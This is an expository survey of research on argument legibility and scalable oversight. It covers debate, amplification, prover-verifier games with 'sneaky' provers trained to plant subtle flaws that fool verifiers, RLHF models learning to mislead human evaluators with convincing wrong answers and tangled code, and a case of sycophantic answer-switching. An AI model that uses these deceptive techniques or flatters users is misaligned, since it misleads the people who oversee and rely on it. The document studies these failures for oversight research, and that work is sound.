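# What makes an argument legible to a weaker judge

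## Arguments, judges and the gap in ability between them

In research on the oversight of AI systems, an argument is legible if someone who could not have produced it can check it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". A *prover* makes a claim and argues for it. A *judge*, who may be a person or another model, must accept or reject the claim but could not settle it alone. The prover is more capable than the judge and may be dishonest, so the judge must rely mostly on what it can check in the argument.

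Anyone who asks a language model a hard enough question is in the judge's position. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe users who receive arguments they could not have written, from multistep derivations to audits of long schedules. Reading such an argument in full does not tell the user whether to accept its claim, because a model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer.

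### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can often check an answer that they could not have found, and the hope of overseeing a more capable system rests on this. The mathematician Jack Edmonds used the same observation to set a standard for good theorems in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (Edmonds, 1965). He imagined a supervisor who sends an assistant to find the best solution to a problem, together with some further information about the problem. A theorem meets the standard if that information lets the supervisor verify, easily and with certainty, that no better solution exists. Edmonds added that a good check does not imply a good method of search, since the assistant "might have to kill himself with work" to find the information.

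Whole numbers give clear examples. A number is composite if it is the product of two smaller numbers. In 1903 Frank Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is composite. As Pratt recounts in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975), Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors, but he convinced his audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by working out 2^67 and the product 193707721 × 761838257287 on paper. The audience did not need to know how he had found the two numbers. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) makes the same point about factoring methods in general. When a method ends by naming a factor, anyone can test that factor, so nobody has to prove that the method always works. This matters for AI systems because a judge usually cannot follow their inner workings.

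Some answers are hard to check even after someone has found them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguish tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, from tasks a person can judge but not perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built simulated robot. They compare these levels to two classes of problems from complexity theory: P, which a computer can solve quickly, and NP, whose solutions it can check quickly. Tasks beyond both levels have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to spot unaided.

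An argument can sometimes help a judge assess an answer of this last kind. Irving and colleagues give the example of the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman program, is a good one. But if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end, the novice can see who has the higher score. The finished game is evidence for the move but not proof, because the move's worth depends on every possible continuation and the novice has watched only one.

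Overseers of AI systems need help of this sort because training a system on a task requires someone or something to assess how well it is doing (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). The rules of Go provide this assessment, and a person can judge whether a system drives well. But a single person cannot take in enough to judge how well a system handles economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Developers may then fall back on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, and a system under strong pressure to raise that number may learn to manipulate users. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), software cannot simply replace the person, because many tasks of interest have subjective or fuzzy descriptions and checking the output takes human judgement.

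Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as the question of how to correctly reward desired behaviour in superhuman systems. According to Kirchner and colleagues, many proposed solutions share the hypothesis that telling a right answer from a wrong one is easier than producing a right one. Factoring fits this hypothesis well, because multiplying the factors checks the answer. Whether economic policy also fits is an open question, and the factoring example doesn't help answer it.

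### Two numbers, 8051 and 8053

In a school mathematics contest around 1960, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051 without a pocket calculator. Trial division would have worked. This means trying the possible divisors one by one, up to the square root of 8051, which is a little under 90. He thought he could finish in time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer way, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The cleverer way was to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A prover who claims that 8051 is composite can write down 83 × 97, and the judge can check it with one multiplication.

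The number 8053 is prime, so the prover has no pair of factors to show, but can instead use the plain argument of ruling factors out. If 8053 were the product of two smaller numbers, they could not both exceed its square root, which is about 89.7, so 8053 would have a prime factor no larger than 89. The prover divides 8053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and gets a remainder every time. For example, the remainder is 1 on division by 2, 3 on division by 5, and 43 on division by 89. To check this argument in full, the judge has to repeat all 24 divisions.

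A dishonest prover can offer an argument of the same form for the false claim that 8051 is prime. It also lists 24 divisions. The only prime up to 89 that divides 8051 is 83, so 23 of the divisions are correct and the other must be false. The prover might write that the remainder for 83 is 2. That line looks like the others, so a judge who does not redo the division has no reason to doubt it.

The imbalance between one multiplication and 24 divisions is partly due to the use of trial division. Pratt proved that every prime *p* has a proof of primality of at most 4 log₂ *p* lines, each of which a computer can check quickly. For 8053 that limit is 51 lines, so trial division is no worse. For a prime of a hundred digits the limit is about 1,300 lines, while trial division would take longer than any computer could run.

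### The parts of an argument

A *step* is one inference from stated premises to a stated conclusion, and a *premise* is a claim that the step takes as given. In the argument about 8053, each division is a step that starts from two numbers, such as 8053 and 83, and ends with the conclusion that the division leaves a remainder. One more step leads to the conclusion that 8053 is prime. Its premises include the 24 results, the rule about square roots and the claim that the list omits no prime up to 89.

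The steps of an argument can be arranged as an *argument tree*, with the main claim at the top and each claim above the claims that support it. The claims at the bottom are the *leaves*, which the argument does not support further and the judge must accept or check directly. For example, the claim that the list omits no prime is a leaf. The rule about square roots is also a leaf if the prover merely asserts it, but not if the prover adds the short justification above. Whoever writes the argument decides how far down the tree goes.

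Trees can also hold arguments in ordinary prose. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked experts to read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make a claim about each, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Under the claim the expert placed subclaims, and under each subclaim quotations from the review, which served as leaves. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the steps. The judges gave each step a probability between 0% and 100%, whereas a judge of long division only has to mark each step right or wrong. Much of what people want AI systems to argue about is closer to the film reviews than to long division.

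An *honest prover* argues only for claims it takes to be correct, using steps it takes to be sound. A *dishonest prover* gives whatever argument will get the judge to accept the claim. Experimenters usually make a prover dishonest by assigning it that role. Kirchner and colleagues gave one model two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and convincing incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Honesty does not guarantee a good argument. The model of Zhang and colleagues allows for an honest system that answers a fair question inadequately, and for a human who carries out a check wrongly.

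### Debate and amplification

Two proposals from 2018 recur throughout the literature. Irving and colleagues introduced *debate*, in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The exchange follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest.

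In *amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. To compare two transit system designs, for instance, the person might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful for harder questions in the next round.

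Both methods rely on breaking a question into parts. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate, a debater with a position to defend answers it. Neither 2018 paper tested whether people can perform their role in these methods on realistic questions. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge.

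### How a judge can be weaker

A judge may lack *skill*. Kirchner and colleagues had smaller language models check larger models' solutions to grade-school math problems. Both models saw the whole problem, but the larger one was better at solving it.

A judge can also lack *knowledge*, which is a different kind of gap. Someone who can divide but doesn't know that testing primes up to the square root is enough could confirm all 24 divisions of 8053 and still not see why they prove it is prime. Ought's longer-term aim was for judges to spot-check experts' arguments in fields completely unfamiliar to the judges.

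A judge can also be short of *time* and attention. The human judges in Kirchner and colleagues' study had a time limit. Zhang and colleagues note that a person can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may be unable to verify a long proof in a single pass. A judge with time for one calculation can check the whole case that 8051 is composite, but only one of the 24 divisions in the case that 8053 is prime.

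Finally, a judge may lack *access to information*. Experimenters like this gap because they can create it at will. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the questions are about a short story that only the debaters can read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports debates in which the debaters quote evidence and the judge may ask them questions. Irving and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

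An experiment on one of these gaps may reveal little about another. A quotation can make up for a judge's lack of access to a text, provided the prover cannot fake it, but it does not help a judge who has read the whole text and cannot follow the reasoning. A good result in an experiment that hides a story from the judge is therefore weak evidence about how well a judge could assess a superhuman mathematician's arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) addresses this by testing debate on tasks that span a range of gaps.

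Experimenters also have to confirm that the gap exists. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of what judges believed before the debate, since a judge who is right afterwards may already have known the answer. Ought made a similar check by showing people the claims about film reviews without any arguments. Their median estimate of the chance that a claim was true was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Prior beliefs can also do harm because an advanced system may learn to exploit a judge's biases and intuitions, a failure known as *judge hacking*.

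### Candidate definitions

Researchers have proposed or implied several conditions for an argument to count as legible. One is that the judge has a low error rate, accepting correct claims from an honest prover (completeness) and rejecting incorrect ones whatever a dishonest prover says (soundness). Others are that the judge can assess each step without seeing the rest, or that no step takes more than a set amount of effort to check. An argument might also count as legible because it rests on facts the judge can verify independently, or because someone could find any flaw in it.

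## Legibility defined by the judge's error rates

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) define *checkability*, a measurable stand-in for legibility, by the judge's error rates. They took its two conditions, completeness and soundness, from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

### Completeness and soundness

Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution, including a final answer. Write correct(x, z) = 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). A prover π writes the solution π(x) to each problem x, and H is the family of models to which the prover belongs. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

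- *Completeness*: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The definition requires that the honest prover always find the right answer and convince the verifier of it, and that no prover of the same family ever convince the verifier of a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to one family because they want to know whether a judge can trust a system of a certain size, architecture and training, so the judge only needs protection from systems of that kind.

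Soundness is a demanding condition because it must hold against every prover. Suppose a judge has time to redo only one of the 24 divisions that show 8053 is prime, and picks it at random. If a dishonest prover claims that 8051 is also prime and gives a false remainder for its division by 83, the judge catches the lie one time in 24. But the prover can do better by leaving out 83, showing 23 correct divisions and asserting that no prime is missing. A judge who only redoes divisions will accept that argument every time. Soundness depends on the best available lie, so sometimes catching the false remainder doesn't make the judge sound.

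No person or neural network meets these conditions perfectly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a standard version that limits each error rate. The verifier must accept a true claim from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c, and reject a false claim from any prover with probability at least 1 − ε_s. The sum ε_c + ε_s must be less than 1, which excludes guessing. A judge who ignores the argument and accepts 70% of all claims has ε_c = 0.3 and ε_s = 0.7, which add up to exactly 1.

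Kirchner and colleagues relax the conditions less formally. They expect the helpful prover to be right on most problems drawn from some distribution, and the verifier to accept most of its correct solutions. Instead of full soundness, they ask only that the verifier rarely accept wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks. This is the larger concession, because that set may not include the most convincing wrong solution.

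### The prover-verifier game

The training method comes from a game between two neural networks. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that answer is wrong. If the correct answer is yes, the same answer earns both networks a reward, so the verifier can use the prover's help. If it is no, the prover is rewarded only when it misleads the verifier.

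In one task, a verifier that could process only part of a 10-by-10 image had to decide whether the image contained a plus sign of a given colour. The prover learned to send the location of the plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to check whether the plus was actually there.

The game works as intended if the verifier commits to a rule for judging arguments before it sees the problem, and the prover then chooses its best response to that rule. A stable outcome of a game in which one player commits first and the other responds is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. If the prover commits first instead, the verifier can adapt and use any informative message against it, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can state the right answer without developing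 a method of checking.

Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues shows that a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy the completeness and soundness conditions in their definition if and only if the two belong to this kind of equilibrium, in which the verifier leads. The theorem assumes that H contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The verifier loses utility whenever its score differs from the true correctness of a solution. The prover is helpful half the time and sneaky the other half. It always earns more for a solution that fits its role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) than for one that does not, and among solutions that fit, it earns more for the more convincing one.

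The proof first shows that the players are not in equilibrium if either condition fails. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, a sneaky prover that can write anything will submit it, and the verifier will lose utility that a flawless verifier would have kept. If completeness fails, either the helpful prover gave a wrong answer and would gain by switching to a right one, or the verifier rejected a right answer and lost utility by doing so. Conversely, if both conditions hold, no player can gain by changing strategy.

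This proof requires provers to be unrestricted. If H contains every mapping, then for any wrong solution there is a prover that writes it, so soundness means that the verifier accepts no wrong solutions. The proof also assumes that the available verifiers include a flawless one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models are only a subset of all mappings, that their outputs are partly random, and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day add that in the 2021 game the link between equilibria and valid proofs no longer holds once the limits on the players' strategies, such as the rule that the prover is deterministic, are relaxed. The theorem gives a reason to train models on this game, but it can't be used to certify any particular trained model.

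### Training helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried the method on grade-school word problems with known answers. They used models from the GPT-4 family after light training on written mathematics. They trained the prover and the verifier on separate halves of the problems.

In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against this fixed verifier, with a prompt that assigned its role. In the sneaky role, the prompt called for a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Both models returned to their original weights for the next round, but the verifier's examples then included the latest deceptions, so a trick that had fooled one verifier was less likely to fool the next.

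The flaws became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. OpenAI's short summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes two sneaky solutions to this problem. The round 1 solution gets Shawna's age right but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 for Shawna and 5 × 15 = 75 for her father. Both multiplications are correct, so a judge who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

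A verifier can do well in such training without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues warned that it may instead learn to spot a "tell", an irrelevant feature that dishonest arguments happen to share. They tested for this by freezing the verifier and continuing to optimise the prover, or the messages themselves, to win its acceptance. On the plus-sign task, the verifier from the adversarial game still rejected nearly all false claims, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

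Kirchner and colleagues seem to have met this problem with one version of their reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The version they preferred put convincingness first by penalising every solution that scored below the average for its problem and role. Under that reward, the small model could separate the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance by the last round.

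They also attacked the finished verifiers with newly trained provers that had only a sneaky role. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three kinds of attack from round 1 onwards, for as long as the attacks ran. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three kinds succeeded until round 4. Neither result proves soundness, since some other attack might have worked.

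### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 raters at most 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. The raters saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and were not told whether their judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four raters whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

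Training for correct answers alone made the solutions harder to judge. The prover became much better at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a check would be most useful. Length may explain some of this drop, because a rater with 45 seconds may not finish a long solution.

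Checkability training avoided this loss. When the prover was trained with a verifier that had a thousandth of its computing power, the raters became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model.

Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were barely readable. In one answer to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would define "useful concepts", turned ages into dollars and got a total of 385 dollars. When the verifier and prover had equal computing power, the provers solved problems well but their solutions were not very legible,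 and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as a cause. The result at equal size may also have occurred because a verifier that can solve the problem has less need of a clear argument, so the prover has less reason to write one.

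The transfer from small models to people suggests that both find some of the same things hard to check. But the evidence is better for honest mistakes than for deliberate deception. The incorrect solutions in the main study came from the helpful prover and from models trained without a sneaky role. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Its ten raters had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and fell in later rounds. Either subtler flaws or fatigue could explain the fall, and practice may have hidden part of it.

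The pilot matters because soundness covers every prover in the family, including dishonest ones and those that nobody has trained yet. If its result is right, the later sneaky provers exposed weaknesses that the human judges had from the start. The main study therefore supports the claim that checkability training helps people tell a well-meaning prover's right answers from its wrong ones, but how well people would do against a prover trying to fool them is much less certain.

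### The legibility tax

The checkable prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, training for checkability improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the other.

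The tax may partly arise because a language model works out its answer in the same text it writes for the weak verifier, so it may have to reason in a way that suits the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their measurement may be too pessimistic for this reason. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a legible justification. They also worry that pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions.

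Kim and Lee tried this division of labour, but first changed the definition. In the 2024 version, a prover that gets even one problem wrong fails completeness, however easy its other solutions are to check. Kim and Lee make correctness a separate condition, so completeness requires only that if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of legibility, since a mathematician who sometimes errs can still write proofs that others can check.

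Kim and Lee's system starts with a *solver* trained only to get answers right. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's work for the verifier and must keep the same final answer. They call this "faithful", meaning only that the final answer is unchanged. A sneaky translator knows the right answer and argues for a wrong one. They prove a counterpart of the 2024 theorem in which the equilibria are the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answers and both completeness and soundness hold.

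The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was based on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, and the original Llama model scored 9.6%.

These figures show that translation preserved accuracy, as expected from a translator that is rewarded for copying the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. There is only limited evidence that the translations were easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. The comparison with 22.3% is also uncertain because the ordinary prover had to write its proof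 without reasoning beforehand, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of the tax they observed.

One of their examples shows how a solution can pass the formal test and still be hard to call legible. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that today's number is 126, then gives 168 as the answer without adding 42 and 126. The sneaky translator also works out 126 but gives that as the answer. To tell the right answer from the wrong one, the judge has to notice that an addition is missing and do it. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the judge might be unable to supply the missing step.

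### Error rates as a yardstick

The library example passes because correct(x, z) depends only on the final answer. A solution counts as correct if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and as incorrect if its only mistake is a slip at the end that makes the answer wrong. The human raters, however, were told to judge the whole solution. If a rater rejected a right answer for bad reasoning, the study would apparently have counted that as an error.

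A judge can also meet the definition's two conditions without using the argument. If it can solve every problem itself, it only has to compare its answer with the prover's. Error rates therefore indicate legibility only when the judge could not have settled the claim alone.

A more serious difficulty is the need for known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used them to train both models and to count the raters' mistakes. Scalable oversight, however, is meant for questions on which nobody has a trusted answer. On a question of economic policy, for example, a judge may have an error rate that is impossible to measure. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on many subjects where answers exist and hoping that legibility carries over to others, but their experiment covered only one set of easy mathematics problems and did not test this.

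Even a well-measured error rate may not predict whether the judge is right about a particular argument. The formal conditions cover every problem, but experiments report averages over a set of problems, so a judge with a low average error rate could still be wrong every time on one type of claim. In an experiment by Hammond and Adam-Day, a model with advice from a stronger model checked programs, some of which contained a small bug. To look for consistent errors, they ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the checker got wrong every time. Most of their methods produced fewer of these than a checker working alone, though some remained.

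Zhang and colleagues want a limit on the probability of accepting each individual false claim, not just a low average error rate, and they derive this limit from the structure of the task. If a schedule must meet J requirements and fails at least one, checking one requirement chosen at random will expose the failure with probability at least 1/J. This holds for every faulty schedule and can be established without a set of past schedules with known faults. However, someone must show that the task has this structure and that the person doing the check is reliable enough.

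Someone who relies on an accepted claim also needs to know how often the prover is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of the prover's claims are correct, then 90% of the accepted claims are correct. If only a tenth are correct, then only 50% of the accepted claims are correct, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. Anil and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by requiring that the verifier never accept a false claim. The problem remains for any judge that sometimes accepts false claims, and it will tend to get worse on harder questions because the prover will be wrong more often.

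Finally, the definition does not identify what makes an argument legible. Checkability is a relation between a prover, a family of possible liars, a verifier and a set of problems, so it assigns no value to a single argument. Kirchner and colleagues imposed no structure on the solutions and let training find whatever the verifier could judge. They acknowledged this limit and hoped others would propose further definitions. Someone trying to write a more checkable argument, or deciding whether to trust one on a question without a known answer, needs to know which features to look for.

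Definitions based on an argument's structure try to supply those features, and experimenters can use error rates to test them. On questions with known answers, they can give a judge arguments with and without a feature, let a dishonest prover exploit any weaknesses the feature doesn't rule out, and compare how often the judge is wrong.

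## How legibility differs from readability, persuasiveness and faithfulness

Kirchner and colleagues' phrase for legible reasoning, "clear and easy to check", joins two properties that can come apart. People may also take a text to be checkable because it convinces them, or because it seems to show how a model reached its answer. A text can have any one of these four properties without the other three:

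- *Readability*: the judge can follow the text with little effort. The sentence "8051 is prime, as anyone can see" is easy to read. But it will not convince a doubter, it does not describe how the prover reached the claim, and it contains no step to check.
- *Persuasiveness*: the judge comes to believe the claim. A page of dense notation by a famous mathematician may convince a reader who cannot follow a line of it, even if the mathematician reached the result by a hunch.
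- *Faithfulness*: the text describes how the prover really reached its answer. A prover's own working in a private shorthand is faithful, but nobody else can read it, check it or find it convincing.
- *Checkability*: the judge can catch errors. Suppose a prover claims that 8053 is composite and writes, in binary, 1010011 × 1100001 = 1111101110101. Few people can read that at sight, and it does not show where the factors came from. But a judge with a calculator soon finds that the product is 8051 and rejects the argument.

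Completeness and soundness concern the last of these. The other three are often easier to observe, so people can mistake them for it.

### Text that is easy to follow

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, which is working that comes before the final answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to score this text from 0 to 4 on legibility and *coverage*. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning without help. Gibberish and text entirely in a different language from the prompt get 0, while text that is easy to follow throughout gets 4. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the final answer.

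Neither the legibility score nor the coverage score depends on whether the reasoning is good. The instructions to the scoring model use the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, so the longest side is √(9 + 16) = 5. One sample chain of thought works this out, then decides it was wrong, invokes a fictitious "Newton's law of triangles" and takes a cube root to get 2.92, though the final answer is still 5. It gets 4 on both scores because a reader can follow it and it contains the correct derivation. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question is in English. The line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage because it omits the steps that lead to 25.

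These rules suit the purpose of Emmons and colleagues, who want an early warning if models begin to reason in ways people cannot read. They score only responses with a correct final answer, because models write worse text when a question is too hard for them, and they do not want to measure ability. On difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, five models averaged between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage.

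However, a judge's main problem is wrong answers, and the study leaves those out. The high scores suggest that people could read what these models write, not that they would notice a mistake in it. The scoring rules also give full coverage to a multiple-choice answer labeled as a guess. That label is useful to someone monitoring the model, but it gives a judge no argument to check.

Van Nostrand (2022), writing on the blog Aceso Under Glass, says an argument has *epistemic legibility* if a reader can see which claims the conclusion rests on and how to check them, and therefore where to disagree. One example is an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, given with a method and a reference. Van Nostrand typed the number at random, so it is almost certainly wrong, but a reader could look up the reference and show that. "Historically, England was rich" is easier to read and may well be true,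 but it gives a critic no figure, method or source to dispute.

Even a careful reader can confuse readability with legibility. Van Nostrand expected *Against the Grain*, James C. Scott's history of the earliest states, to be unusually easy to check because Scott labelled his sources, claims and conclusions so clearly. Van Nostrand discovered the difficulty only when trying to verify the date of the first walled, territorial state. The preface, introduction and first three chapters never define "state", so it was unclear what evidence would count against the date.

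Some advertisements for alternative medicine open with precise, well-sourced figures about the brain, then only hint at what the product does. A judge who checks the figures will find them correct and still not know whether the product works. A dishonest prover could similarly surround a vague step with exact but irrelevant ones.

When readers lack the background to follow an argument, Van Nostrand still counts it as legible if they can tell that they have not understood it. A weaker judge needs at least this awareness, because a judge who wrongly believes they have followed an argument has no reason not to accept it.

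### Text that convinces

An honest prover also has to convince the judge, so persuasiveness is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when wrong answers become more convincing too.

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of or that a second model predicts they would. Since people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this can reward persuasion as well as correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged work that each model produced before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they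 could run on their own tests.

After training, people accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

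Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the other version's.

A model's output can become more persuasive whether it becomes easier or harder to read. The trained question-answering model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, so its arguments were probably easier to follow than before. The trained programming model's code became harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators couldn't work out the logic, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. Wen and colleagues compare wrong programs that the original and trained models wrote for the same problem. The original model's program passed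 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but evaluators could easily find the error in its separate checking function. The trained model's program had no such function and passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model did not receive enough text to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

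Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with the general reward model, this time using the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not retest the other two setups or repeat the human evaluations.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their design. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because human supervisors often have no time to check a long source.

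The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what RLHF usually does. But the dispute is mostly about how realistic the training was, and a simple explanation fits both sides' results. When the judge can't check answers, training does little to reward a prover for being correct, so the prover learns to sound convincing. Once the judge could see the passage, correct answers earned approval more reliably.

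There is also evidence from a deployed system. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed models have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from hired annotators' judgements.

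### Text that reports how the model got there

A checkable argument may have little to do with why the model gave its answer. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a user asked whether a customer was wrong not to tip when collecting food, and a model answered no in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added that they thought the customer was wrong, the model answered yes in 4 of 5. If the model defended its "yes" by citing restaurant wages, a reader could check the point about wages without learning that the user's opinion had changed the answer.

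Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers cannot fully interpret the computation inside a model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) study a narrower question. They measure which steps in a chain of thought changed the model's likely answer, then test whether a reader could identify those steps from the text.

Let s be the prompt and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the same final answer as in its original response. Q(s, a) is that probability once the model has also written step a. The importance of the step is the difference between them, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its *advantage*:

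A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by cutting a response off after each step and having the model finish it 50 times. If 26 of the 50 continuations reach the original answer when the response is cut off just before a step, and 47 do when it is cut off just after, the step's estimated advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate, so the researchers pooled results from neighbouring steps where the probability seemed stable. They called a step *consequential* only if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

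Du and colleagues found an advantage of 0.42 for one step in a response to a competition geometry problem. In that step, the model checked the coordinates of point A for its error and found a wrong sign. An earlier step, which raised the possibility of an error in setting up the problem and proposed checking again, had no effect on the probability. Du and colleagues say that the two self-checks look equally important on the page. The later one is more specific, so a careful reader might favour it, but its wording gives little hint of such a large effect.

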